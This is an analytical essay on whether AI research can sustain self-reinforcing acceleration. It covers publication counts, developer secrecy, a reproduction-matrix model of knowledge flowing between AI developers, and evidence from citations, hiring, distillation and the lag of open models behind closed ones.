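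The exact percentages are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the 352-fold figure is sensitive to small errors in the extrapolation. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate from Ho and colleagues. Better data or many small innovations that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test could account for the difference. Their analysis stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress in reasoning models.

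The number of papers might still matter if each paper had a small chance of containing a breakthrough. If that chance were one in 500,000, a million papers would produce two breakthroughs like the Transformer on average, and doubling the number of papers would double the expected number of breakthroughs. The Transformer's designers also drew on earlier published work, including the attention mechanism. But the chance per paper would have to stay the same as volume grows, which is unlikely for papers produced by using language models to help split the same research into more publications.

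Gundlach and colleagues also raise a problem with measuring progress by efficiency. Compared with LSTMs, a series of ever larger Transformers with a feature called mixture of experts appears to become 63 per cent more efficient every year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same series is always twice as efficient. The first comparison seems to show rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody has discovered anything new, because larger training runs get more out of the same design.

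Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms improve capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers could then publish many better algorithms at conferences without capability improving until more chips were available. This would weaken the link between research and capability in the threshold condition.

### What developers keep to themselves

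A count of papers covers only what researchers choose to publish, and AI developers have the strongest reason to withhold the results that would most help a rival. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, but only 11.5 per cent of AI papers in 2024. They produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024, while their share of notable models grew. The 2024 citation figure may change because papers take time to collect citations.

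Some developers have said why they withhold information about their models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, training method or data, citing competition as well as safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. By 2025, 80 of the 95 notable models came without their training code. One exception is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has published detailed accounts of how it trains its models.

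Selective publication can make the count of papers misleading as well as incomplete. Suppose a developer's AI systems begin to find training methods that each save a tenth of its compute. These methods are worth more than ordinary results, so the developer stops publishing them. Outside researchers use publicly available AI tools to write more papers about older methods. The total rises, even though it no longer includes the research that strengthens the feedback loop. The same tools would raise the total just as much if recursive self-improvement were still far off.

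Withholding also delays publication. After a six-month embargo, a method could be one model generation old by the time it is published. A rise in papers this year may therefore reflect last year's discoveries, or a decision by company lawyers to release results that no longer give their company an advantage.

### 722 mathematics manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. A month before this announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company had made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the collection includes a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

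Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. The checked proofs are still strong evidence of the model's ability, since a person would normally need months or years to produce even a few such papers.

The number of manuscripts OpenAI released, 722, shows very little about how much AI-produced research feeds back into AI development. A result about the zeta function doesn't make the next model cheaper to train. The same ability might help AI systems design better training methods, and verified proofs might be useful as training data, but 72 manuscripts of the same quality would have provided almost the same evidence about either possibility.

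A much smaller result from Google DeepMind is more informative because it shows an AI system speeding up the development of the models it relies on. In 2025, the company announced that AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to improve computer programs, had sped up one component of the software for training Gemini by 23 per cent. This cut Gemini's total training time by a modest 1 per cent.

### What volume can show, and how to improve the count

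Publication counts are good evidence that people and fields are turning to AI. Stanford HAI counts about 34,000 papers on generative AI in 2024 and reports that their number is growing sharply. The United Nations University, citing Stanford HAI's index, reports that AI-related publications in the natural sciences grew by 26 per cent in 2025, much faster than AI papers in computer science had grown the year before. China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. These changes could affect how fast AI develops, if only because researchers who write papers today may later work for a leading developer.

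A larger stock of public ideas could also become more valuable as AI systems get better at searching it. If Chu and Evans are right, good papers in crowded fields go unnoticed because people don't have time to read them, and reading time limits AI systems less. Work by Kusumegi and colleagues already shows a faint sign of this. Authors who adopted language models cited slightly newer work and were 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books. The works they cited also had about 2 per cent lower citation impact. The size of these effects varied between the three repositories. AI research agents that can both find and test neglected ideas might make much more use of old papers.

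The simplest way to improve a count of published research is to leave out work that nobody uses. Stanford HAI applies a similar filter to AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Of about 5.6 million projects, only about 207,000, or 3.7 per cent, have at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like. Stars measure popularity, however, and a better test would be whether later AI systems adopt a published method.

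Even a count of adopted methods should be weighted by how much compute each method saves. Suppose researchers publish 250,000 papers in each of two years. The next model uses ten methods from the first year, each of which cuts training compute by 5 per cent, and one method from the second year, which cuts it by two-thirds. The ten methods together make training about 1.7 times as efficient, while the single method makes it three times as efficient. The second year therefore contributed more, even though it produced the same number of papers and fewer adopted methods. Measuring the compute saved ranks the years correctly, but the methods have to be tested together because improvements can overlap, as they did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

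The count could provide evidence of feedback only if it also recorded how much AI systems contributed to each method and how long the method took to reach a new model. If AI had contributed nothing, the compute saved would be evidence of progress but not of recursive self-improvement. If better AI systems accounted for a growing share of the savings from one model generation to the next, that would suggest the feedback was getting stronger. Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because only four of the 95 notable models of 2025 came with open-source training code.

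## Can developers sustain acceleration together when none could alone?

In Burtsev's model, developers can sustain acceleration together even when none could alone, as long as enough of the improvements each one shares come back to it. A single developer's reproduction number includes only the improvements that return through its own research. But a rival can also adopt the developer's training method, build a better model, and publish a refinement that the original developer then uses. Improvements that would fade inside either company can therefore grow when they pass between the two.

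### The reproduction matrix

Burtsev puts these effects into a reproduction matrix with one row and one column for each developer. The entry in row A and column B measures how strongly B's improvements raise A's later research productivity. Each diagonal entry is a developer's own reproduction number, and the other entries measure transfer between developers.

Each entry is scaled by the frontier hardening that the receiver faces:

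entry in row A, column B = realised gain to A from B's improvements ÷ A's frontier hardening

Suppose developers A and B each get a realised gain of 1.4 from their own improvements and 0.8 from the other's. A faces a hardening of 2, so its own reproduction number is 0.7 and it receives 0.4 from B. B works closer to the limit of current methods and faces a hardening of 4, so its own reproduction number is 0.35 and it receives 0.2 from A. Both get the same amount of help, but it offsets half as much of the difficulty for B because B's research becomes harder twice as fast.

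The matrix describes what happens when developers get slightly ahead of the paths they would otherwise have followed. For each developer,

change in lead per year = vσ × (sum of each entry in its row × that developer's earlier lead − its own lead now)

where v is its throughput and σ its hardening. As with a single developer, throughput changes how fast the leads grow or shrink, but not which of the two happens. That depends on the spectral radius of the matrix, its largest absolute eigenvalue. Above 1 the leads grow, and below 1 they eventually fade.

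Epidemiologists use the same test for populations with several groups. According to *Structure of epidemic models*, each entry in the matrix is the number of new cases that a typical infected member of one group causes in another when everybody is still susceptible. *Why the Spectral Radius?* (Brouwer, 2022) explains geometrically why the spectral radius marks the threshold for an epidemic. Roughly, repeated rounds of infection bring each group's share of new cases towards a fixed value, and once the shares settle, cases in every group grow or shrink by the same factor each round.

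Malaria shows why the diagonal entries are not enough. People don't infect each other directly, and neither do mosquitoes, so both diagonal entries are zero. If each infected person led to four infected mosquitoes, and each of those mosquitoes led to half an infected person on average, cases would still double with every circuit from people to mosquitoes and back. The spectral radius would be the square root of 2, or about 1.41, because a circuit takes two steps.

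### Transfer counts only if it returns

The next table compares networks in which every developer has a reproduction number of 0.7 and would fall well short of the threshold alone.

| Network | Transfer | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers, no exchange | None | 0.7 |
| Two developers, equal exchange | 0.4 each way | 1.1 |
| Leader and follower | 0.8 to the follower, nothing back | 0.7 |
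| Leader and follower, small return flow | 0.7 to the follower, 0.1 back | 0.96 |
| Three developers in a ring | 0.4 from each to the next | 1.1 |
| The same ring with one link cut | 0.4 on the two remaining links | 0.7 |

With equal exchange, if both developers are one unit ahead, each keeps 0.7 of its own lead and gains 0.4 from the other's, so both are 1.1 units ahead after one round of feedback. The ring works the same way, although no developer in it gets anything directly from the one it helps.

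When 0.8 flows only from the leader to the follower, the total transfer is the same as in the equal exchange, but the leader receives none of it. Its lead shrinks to 0.7 of its previous size each round. The follower's gains come from this shrinking lead, so they disappear too. Copying the leader can make the follower much better without raising the network's number.

For two developers that are each below the threshold alone, the network is above it if

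transfer from A to B × transfer from B to A > (1 − A's own number) × (1 − B's own number)

At 0.7 each, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A transfer of 0.4 in each direction gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, well above that. If the total transfer stays at 0.8 but is split unevenly, the smaller flow must be at least about 0.135. A leader can therefore learn less from its followers than they learn from it, as long as it learns something from them.

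The total of 0.8 is meaningful only for the comparison. Measuring B's capability in units half the size would double one transfer entry and halve the other, but their product and the spectral radius would stay the same.

A one-way network can have a larger combined lead than a two-way one for a while. The next table starts one developer with a one-unit lead and shows the two developers' combined lead after each round. For simplicity, it assumes unlimited throughput, so only the rounds matter.

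| Round | Equal exchange | Leader to follower only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.35 |

For the first three rounds, the combined lead is larger in the network that can't sustain it. If each round takes six months, an observer who watched followers catch up for 18 months would probably misjudge which industry was above the threshold.

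A spectral radius above 1 also doesn't prove that developers are sustaining acceleration together. The radius is always at least as large as the largest number on the diagonal, so an isolated laboratory at 1.1 with weak competitors gives the same 1.1 as the equal exchange. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to remove the transfers and recalculate the radius, which would stay at 1.1 for the isolated laboratory and fall to 0.7 for the pair.

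### Closed laboratories, an open ecosystem and global competition

Burtsev simulates three ways of organising AI development, all starting from his weak scenario, in which a single developer reaches AGI after 12.9 years and ASI after 24.7. The effort multiplier scales baseline research productivity, and the times are how long the first developer takes to reach each level.

| Configuration | Effort multiplier | Feedback delay | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
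|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 | 16.53 | 6.13 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 12.58 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 8.97 | 13.42 | 4.45 |

The leading closed laboratory starts at the threshold reproduction number of 1.00, and the other two start below it. The three exchange very little, so the network's reproduction number is only slightly higher than the leader's. The short delay represents fast development cycles inside a company. The laboratories diverge because differences in their internal feedback add up from cycle to cycle.

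All three developers in the open ecosystem start below the threshold, but improvements pass easily between them. This configuration involves the least effort of the three but still has by far the shortest interval between AGI and ASI.

In the global competition configuration, the competitors are blocs of countries. Each bloc starts below the threshold, but uneven transfer of advances between the leading blocs raises the network's number to about 1.15. Transfer takes a full year because rival blocs have to copy each other's advances and fit them into their own systems. This configuration reaches AGI first, but then takes over a year and a half longer than the open ecosystem to get from AGI to ASI.

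Burtsev concludes that total investment helps indicate how fast AI is progressing but doesn't determine how close development is to the threshold. He would treat the structure of the research network as part of the state of AI development, alongside capability.

The simulations illustrate this conclusion but can't test it, because the effort multiplier changes only baseline productivity, which cancels out of the threshold by construction. They also vary effort, delay and transfer at once, though the effect of effort is easy to separate. If we ignore its interaction with the delay, every crossing time is inversely proportional to the multiplier. With a multiplier of 1 everywhere, the open ecosystem would reach AGI after about 7.8 years, the closed laboratories after 10.4 and global competition after about 10.8. The gap between the last two is too small to mean much, given the approximation,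 but global competition clearly comes first in the simulations because of its extra effort.

That effort could take a lot of research labour. Blocs in global competition have 1.5 times the baseline productivity of developers in the open ecosystem. In the Jones model with λ at 0.5, they would need 2.25 times as much research labour to reach that level.

The simulations leave out the fact that money can also buy transfer. The researchers Meta hired from its rivals brought their knowledge with them. Such hiring raises the entries in the buyer's row, but whether it raises the network's number depends on whether any knowledge flows back, for instance because Meta publishes what its new researchers discover.

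### Slow transfer

Improvements spread between companies at different speeds. One method may reach a rival within days, while another may be held back by a six-month embargo like the one reported at Google DeepMind. The threshold still applies despite these differences, for the same reason as with a single developer.

Control theorists have proved this for the general class of equations to which the reproduction matrix belongs, linear systems in which no quantity can push another below zero. According to *Sub-homogeneous positive monotone systems are insensitive to heterogeneous time-varying delays* (2014), such a system settles down under any bounded delays if and only if it would settle down without them, even if the delays differ between links and change over time. So delays in exchanging ideas can neither push a network over the threshold nor bring it back under.

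With unlimited throughput, each developer's lead is a weighted sum of earlier leads, with the weights given by the entries in its row. *Stability and performance analysis of linear positive systems with delays* (2017) finds that the stability of such equations doesn't depend on the length of the delays. *Asymptotic Stability and Decay Rates of Homogeneous Positive Systems* (2014) extends the result to some nonlinear systems and to delays without an upper limit. But if a developer never shares a method, that transfer is gone, and the calculation has to be redone with a smaller entry.

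Delays do change the pace. In the equal exchange with a spectral radius of 1.1 and unlimited throughput, leads double in about 3.6 years if every improvement takes half a year to take effect. If improvements from the other developer take two years instead, doubling takes about 7.4 years. At the starting throughput in Burtsev's scenarios, doubling takes roughly 90 years in either case, because research is so slow that an extra year and a half hardly matters.

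Hardening rises with capability, so a slow network may also fall back below the threshold before many transfers have gone all the way around it. The mathematics of small leads doesn't cover this, which is one reason to give the threshold more weight than the crossing times.

### One frontier or several

In Burtsev's network, A's problems become harder only as A advances. But A and B may be working through the same stock of undiscovered methods. If B finds a cheaper way to train models and publishes it, A can use it but has one fewer method left to discover. B's progress then makes A's research more productive but also makes A's remaining problems harder.

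A small amount of this is enough to undo the result. In the equal exchange, each developer gains 1.4 from its own improvements and 0.8 from the other's, and faces a hardening of 2, so the network's number is 2.2 ÷ 2 = 1.1. If each developer's progress also adds 0.2 to the rate at which the other's problems get harder, the number falls to 2.2 ÷ 2.2 = 1, which removes the whole margin above 1. If each developer's progress uses up the other's opportunities as fast as its own, the number is 2.2 ÷ 4 = 0.55, which is lower than either developer's number alone in the original example.

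Publishing a discovery helps rivals, but it also leaves them one fewer discovery to make. A secret discovery doesn't help them, though they can still make it themselves later. Burtsev's open ecosystem includes only the help, so the 2.8-year interval is probably too short if developers share much of the same frontier.

How far developers share a single pool of possible improvements is an open question. Some discoveries open up more research problems than they solve. Many improvements to the Transformer, for example, only became possible once someone had invented it. In such a case, one developer's progress could make another's research easier in every respect.

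We can model a small amount of shared depletion by subtracting it from the transfer entries. A large amount makes some entries negative, and then neither the theorems about delays nor the usual meaning of the spectral radius carries over. Suppose that the frontier is completely shared, A is one unit ahead of its path, and B is one unit behind. Together they have used up no more of the frontier than expected, so both face the same difficulty as before. A gains 1.4 from its own lead and loses 0.8 because B has less to offer, so the gap between them keeps widening, even though a lead that they shared would fade. A test for growth anywhere in the network would then detect this widening gap between rivals rather than acceleration of the industry.

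### Rivals that discover the same thing

Economists call duplicated research "stepping on toes", and they call the depletion of easy ideas "fishing out". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how the two combine in a developer whose research is fully automated. With a fixed stock of chips, the amount of AI labour rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A. Putting that labour into the Jones equation gives

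dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ, which falls as duplication rises, exceeds β, the fishing-out term. In Burtsev's terms, the reproduction number is λ ÷ β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 1, it is 0.7, as in the examples above. If thousands of copies of one model tend to propose the same experiments, and λ is only 0.5, the reproduction number falls to 0.5. Each developer's entry on the diagonal therefore already accounts for duplication within that developer.

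Duplication between developers is a bigger problem because the model adds up transfers. Suppose five developers each have a reproduction number of 0.4 and receive 0.2 from each of the others. The network's number is 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.2, so together they are above the threshold. But that sum is right only if each developer receives something different from each of the other four. If all four have found the same method, the receiver benefits only once, and the total is 0.6. If the receiver has already found it too, the total is 0.4.

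Smaller entries can still represent duplication, but only if we measure what a developer gets from all its rivals at once. Measuring rivals one at a time and adding up the results would give 1.2 in all three cases. This kind of overlap is common within a single design. In the small Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the improvements together delivered only about two-thirds of the sum of their separate gains, on a logarithmic scale. Nobody has measured how much transfers between developers overlap, but if those between the five developers overlapped to the same degree, their network would score about 0.94, which is too low to sustain acceleration.

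Duplicated work is less of a problem if it always wastes the same share of rivals' effort. It slows their research, but a constant loss only lowers baseline productivity and doesn't change the threshold for sustained acceleration. Duplication matters to the threshold only if it gets worse as AI improves, which seems possible when developers train similar models on similar data and then let the models choose the experiments.

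### Spillovers that are older than AI

Companies learned from each other long before AI could do any research, so a transfer entry in the reproduction matrix can mix two loops that Cunningham and colleagues keep apart: self-feedback from knowledge, and the core loop through AI capability. The entry rises if A's engineers learn a method from B's paper or if they use B's improved model to do their research.

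An example shows how much this can matter. The elasticities below apply to each of two identical developers. They give the effect of 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency on a developer's yearly improvement.

| Source of the effect | Its own efficiency | The other's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| AI assistance | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Each developer's hardening is one minus its own knowledge effect, or 0.7. Its own reproduction number is 0.20 ÷ 0.7 = 0.29, and the other developer adds (0.35 + 0.10) ÷ 0.7 = 0.64, so the network's reproduction number is 0.93. Without AI assistance, the network's number would still be 0.35 ÷ 0.7 = 0.5, so more than half of what looks like recursive self-improvement would come from people reading each other's papers.

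Suppose the two developers then become more open, and the knowledge each gains from the other rises from 0.35 to 0.45. The network's number goes up from 0.93 to 1.07 and crosses the threshold, although AI's contribution is unchanged. AI is still necessary for the result, because without it the number would be 0.64.

Ordinary spillovers alone are unlikely to push an industry over the threshold, because the two knowledge effects would have to add up to more than 1. Estimates for whole fields, from agriculture to semiconductors, already include what companies learn from each other, and they are well below 1. A network number above 1 would therefore be good evidence that AI assistance was contributing. A rise in the number would be much weaker evidence that AI assistance was growing, unless we also knew that developers hadn't become more open in the meantime.

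### A company or an industry?

The same two developers have three different reproduction numbers: 0.29 for each company alone, 0.93 for the network, and 0.86 for the whole industry treated as one large developer. In the last case, everything the two learn from each other counts as self-feedback, so hardening is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, while AI assistance contributes 0.30.

The figures of 0.93 and 0.86 are consistent. For identical developers, both measures exceed 1 when the four elasticities sum to more than 1. Below that threshold they differ because knowledge passing between companies counts as transfer in the network and as lower hardening in the merged industry. A claim that AI development has "reached 0.9" therefore means little unless readers know where the system's boundary lies.

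The difference between 0.29 and 0.93 is more serious. Self-sustaining acceleration can't rely on growing outside inputs, and a rival's published method is an outside input to a company but not to the industry. A company's own number is therefore the right one for judging whether it could keep accelerating if its rivals stopped publishing, while the network's number is the right one for judging whether AI progress as a whole will sustain its own acceleration.

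The number also depends on which developers are inside the boundary. If one of the five weak developers stopped its research, the number for the rest would fall from 1.2 to 1.0, and if two stopped it would fall to 0.8. In the ring of three, losing any one developer breaks the ring and leaves the other two at 0.7. A pause by one company could therefore slow the others far more than its share of the industry's spending would suggest, or hardly at all if it used their research but contributed nothing to it.

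Sharing ideas makes the industry's feedback stronger than a single company's, but competition for revenue usually makes the industry's economic loop weaker. Suppose that better models would give a company an economic loop with a strength of 0.8, but that 0.5 of it comes from customers who leave a rival. The rival then has less to spend on its own chips, so the strength for the two companies together is only 0.3.

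Existing data often mix figures for individual developers with figures for the whole industry. To estimate the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency growth from studies of language models by many developers, and part of the growth in effort from staff numbers at leading companies. If both triple every year, the estimated return is 1. But if a third of a company's efficiency growth, in logarithms, came from outsiders' ideas, the return to its own effort would be only 0.67. If effort across the whole industry merely doubled, because smaller developers and universities grew more slowly, the industry's return would be 1.58.

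Better reporting by companies would solve only part of this problem. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish their research spending, their use of AI and the efficiency of their models. A company can measure all three itself, but it can't easily estimate how much progress it would have made without its rivals' discoveries.

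## Can the flow of knowledge between developers be measured?

Outsiders can trace some of the knowledge that passes between developers through papers, patents, job changes and model releases, but they can't tell how much it speeds up anyone's research. Most of this evidence shows knowledge spreading from its source, whereas developers can sustain acceleration together only if some knowledge also flows back to that source.

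According to Burtsev, one developer's improvement can reach another because developers watch their competitors, exchange scientific information, reuse software, hire from the same pool of people, share infrastructure and sometimes use the same models and tools. An entry in his reproduction matrix combines all of these, and the values in his simulations are illustrative. To measure an entry for real developers, a researcher would have to know who produced an improvement, who received it, and how much it helped the receiver's later research.

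### Papers and patents

A citation between two developers' papers gives a date and a direction for the flow of knowledge. If a paper from developer B cites one from developer A, B's researchers at least knew of A's work. They may not have used it, though, and if B copies a method without publishing anything, there is no citation.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, with 1.8 million citations from these papers and 2.3 million to them. Industry-funded papers increasingly cited one another, but the preference was slight, at about 2 per cent. Because this figure covers industry as a whole, it combines companies' citations of their own work, which belong on the diagonal of a reproduction matrix, with their citations of other companies' work, which belong off it.

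Much of the relevant research is also missing from conference papers. The industry-funded share of these papers fell from 11 per cent in 2020 to 9 per cent in 2022, which Gnewuch and Ruas think could mean that big companies were moving to their own publishing channels. OpenAI already publishes mostly through its own channels.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge flows both ways between companies and universities. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) tracks citations in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Citations shifted towards academic work until 2012 and towards industry's from 2013, and the flow has become more balanced. Papers that companies and universities wrote together account for about 30 per cent of citations, and these citations have no clear direction. The two sectors can exchange knowledge this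 way even if no leading developer gets its own improvements back.

In the Chinchilla paper, DeepMind corrected OpenAI's earlier advice on balancing model size and training data, so knowledge clearly passed from OpenAI to DeepMind. OpenAI may then have used the correction to train GPT-4, but we can't tell from its report on that model, which gives no details of the training method.

Citations can miss most of the knowledge that flows back from technology to science, even when both sides publish. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) estimates how much scientific articles draw on patents, as well as the reverse. Only 2 per cent of 40,309 engineering articles from 1990 to 2012 cited a patent, but in a similar sample, 79 per cent cited at least one scientific work that a patent had also cited. Articles with a 1 per cent higher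 estimated influence from patents were 2.8 per cent more likely to cite one, so the estimate seems to capture a real flow. The same approach might reveal unacknowledged influence between AI developers, but only where they publish or patent their work. Developers have a good reason not to patent a valuable training method, because a patent must describe an invention fully enough for others to copy it.

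### People, tools and suppliers

Public profiles often show when researchers change employers, but not what they knew or whether the new employer used that knowledge. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) treats such moves as a way for one company's AI investment to raise another's productivity, since people learn many of the relevant skills on the job. It covers companies in general, not leading AI developers. Moves in both directions between two laboratories would suggest an exchange of knowledge. But hiring a researcher differs from reading a rival's paper, because the old employer loses the researcher's labour as well as its exclusive knowledge.

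A developer can also use a rival's model as a research tool, for example by having its engineers write training code with the rival's coding agent. This is the most direct form of transfer through AI, because an improvement in the rival's model can immediately raise the developer's research productivity. Billing records show how much the developer uses the agent, but not what its engineers would have achieved without it.

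Spending could still give a rough estimate. Suppose A spends 2 per cent of its research budget on B's agents. If A divides that budget sensibly, 1 per cent more work from the agents adds about 0.02 per cent to A's research effort. If 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency at B lets its agents do 2 per cent more useful work per dollar, A's research effort rises by 0.04 per cent. With a return to research of 1, the matrix entry is 0.04, a tenth of the transfer that lifted the two developers in the earlier example above the threshold. If A spent 20 per cent of its budget on B's agents, the entry would be 0.4. B earns revenue and may learn from how A's engineers use its agents, but A's own discoveries don't automatically reach B.

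Knowledge can pass through a shared supplier to other developers, and back to the developer it came from, even when none of them publish anything. Suppose developer A buys training environments, which are simulated tasks for a model to practise on, and asks for harder programming problems. The supplier finds a cheaper way to build them and sells the improved environments to both A and developer B. A gets back part of what it contributed, and B gains too. Contracts would show which developers share a supplier, but not what the supplier learned from each. If the supplier had invented the better problems by itself, A and B would still improve at the same time, even though neither had learned from the other.

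### How far behind are open models?

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and build on them, so downloads and derived models show knowledge spreading from the model's developer. But they rarely show whether a closed developer, which keeps its own parameters private, has studied the model and adopted something from it.

Knowledge also passes from closed models to open ones through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival's outputs. The rival may notice an unusual number of queries, but it can't see what the developer does with the answers. Similar wording in the two models' outputs is weak evidence of distillation, because both may have trained on the same web pages. Distillation can pass on a capability without revealing the method behind it, and the rival gains nothing unless it later learns from the new model.

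The best-known measure of this spread is the lag between open and closed models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the open model with the highest ECI score and found the latest date when the world's best model was not significantly better. To allow for measurement error, they repeated the comparison on resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

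When the researchers required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. The best score rises by about 14 points a year, or 7 points in six months, so the six-month lag fits this gap better than the shorter lag does. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2, three days after Kimi K2.6 came out.

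Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results with longer lags of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

A short lag between developers can have causes other than copying, though copying probably explains some of it. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, appeared only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. But DeepSeek's researchers may have worked out their method independently once they knew such a model was possible. Open and closed developers also read the same papers and may use the same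 suppliers, so they could stay a few months apart without learning much from each other.

Training compute doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much as its speculative estimate for GPT-5, yet less than six months after GPT-5, K2.5 scored only two points lower. Moonshot might have trained on OpenAI's outputs, discovered more efficient methods itself or tuned its model to public benchmarks.

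These explanations predict different changes in the lag. If open developers mainly copy, the lag should grow when closed developers restrict access to their models. If open developers discover methods independently, such restrictions should make little difference. If shared inputs keep the two groups close, both should improve at about the same time when a better input becomes available. The lag is one month longer than Epoch AI's previous estimate of three months, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, but this increase is too small to favour any of the explanations.

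Even proof that followers copy leaders would show only that knowledge reaches the followers. The lag fails the two-worlds test because it could be four months whether the leaders adopted many improvements from open models or none.

### Measuring networks of technologies

Economists have measured similar structures in patents, where the data are much better. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, used 1.8 million US patents to test whether progress in one field predicts later progress in the fields that build on it. They used citations between 1975 and 1994 to calculate how strongly each field drew on every other field and how long the influence took to appear. They then combined these links with the number of patents the source fields had produced over the previous ten years to predict the number of patents in each field for each year from 1995 to 2004.

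Acemoglu and colleagues left out citations within a field in their main test, because a field's past and future patents may rise together for other reasons, such as growing government funding. Their predictions still explained about 55 per cent of the variation in patenting across 36 fields, partly because large fields tend to stay large. When they tested only whether a field produced more patents than usual after its source fields had done so, the predictions explained 14 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in predicted patents was still associated with a rise of roughly 8 per cent in actual patents.

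For example, coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology had similar patenting rates in the decade from 1975. An important source field for coatings then grew substantially faster than one for nuclear and X-ray technology. In the ten years after 1995, coatings patents grew twice as fast as nuclear and X-ray patents. Acemoglu and colleagues also tested the links in reverse and confirmed that the source fields were central, though their results depend on including at least some computer and communications fields.

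Past links can therefore help predict progress, but this does not show whether a network sustains its own acceleration. In their basic model, Acemoglu and colleagues scale each field's links to add up to 100 per cent. If every field is one unit ahead, each receives one unit, so the spectral radius is 1 whatever the data. A reproduction matrix also needs the absolute strength of the links, which Acemoglu and colleagues set aside because they were comparing fields with each other.

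In *Technology networks* (2018), Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues looked for knowledge that returns to its source. They sorted the patents of about 500,000 companies into 121 technology classes and more than 3,000 regions. They drew a link from one class to another if regions strong in the first were later strong in the second more often than chance would explain. They estimated the effect of chance by generating 1,000 randomised versions of the data for each pair of years.

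Links that form a closed loop create a self-reinforcing cycle. Napolitano and colleagues call the classes in these loops the core. They use the term periphery for classes that benefit from the core without contributing to a loop. To detect loops, they calculate the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which is above zero only if a loop exists.

In the early 1980s, the core and periphery together accounted for about 10 per cent of patents. By the last decade of the data, which end in 2011, they accounted for almost 80 per cent, although they contained only about half of the classes. This suggests that technologies grow faster when they reinforce each other. But growing technologies may also form links more easily, so the causation could partly run the other way.

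A loop of knowledge flowing between developers would not be enough on its own for self-sustaining acceleration in AI. Any loop produces exponential growth in Napolitano and colleagues' simple model because they record links only as present or absent and leave out ideas getting harder to find. Two developers with reproduction numbers of 0.7 that each gain 0.1 from the other form a loop, but their network's reproduction number is only 0.8, below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

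### Applying these methods to AI developers

Dividing AI developers into core and periphery would help distinguish those whose results flow back to the leaders from those that only copy the leaders. But a few companies provide far less data than a patent office. The 121 technology classes have 14,520 possible one-way links, and thousands of regions provide evidence about them. Five developers have only 20 possible links, but each developer has just one history. If all five improve after better chips arrive, researchers have no other groups of developers to compare them with to find out whether they also learned from each other.

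The links between developers can also change too quickly for these methods. The links between technology fields in one decade correlated above 0.9 with those in the next, but an AI developer can stop publishing or cut off a rival's access within a day. Patent records lag too far behind to show such changes. The 2014 database that Napolitano and colleagues used was reliable only up to 2011, and AI developers release several generations of models in three years.

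A better record would list training methods, the compute each one saves, and when each developer adopted it. Suppose developer A introduces a method in January, developer B adopts it in May and improves it in September, and A adopts the improved version in November. These dates would show a possible loop, and the compute A saved by using the improved version would help measure the loop's strength. Researchers would still have to find out whether A took the improvement from B or discovered it independently.

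An outside evaluator could keep such a record and publish only the totals. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It also received non-public information, including how the companies used these models. METR was studying the risks from AI agents, not the spread of training methods, but its work shows that four competitors were willing to give the same evaluator access.

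### Secrecy

An evaluator with access may still be unable to publish what it learns. In November 2026, Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

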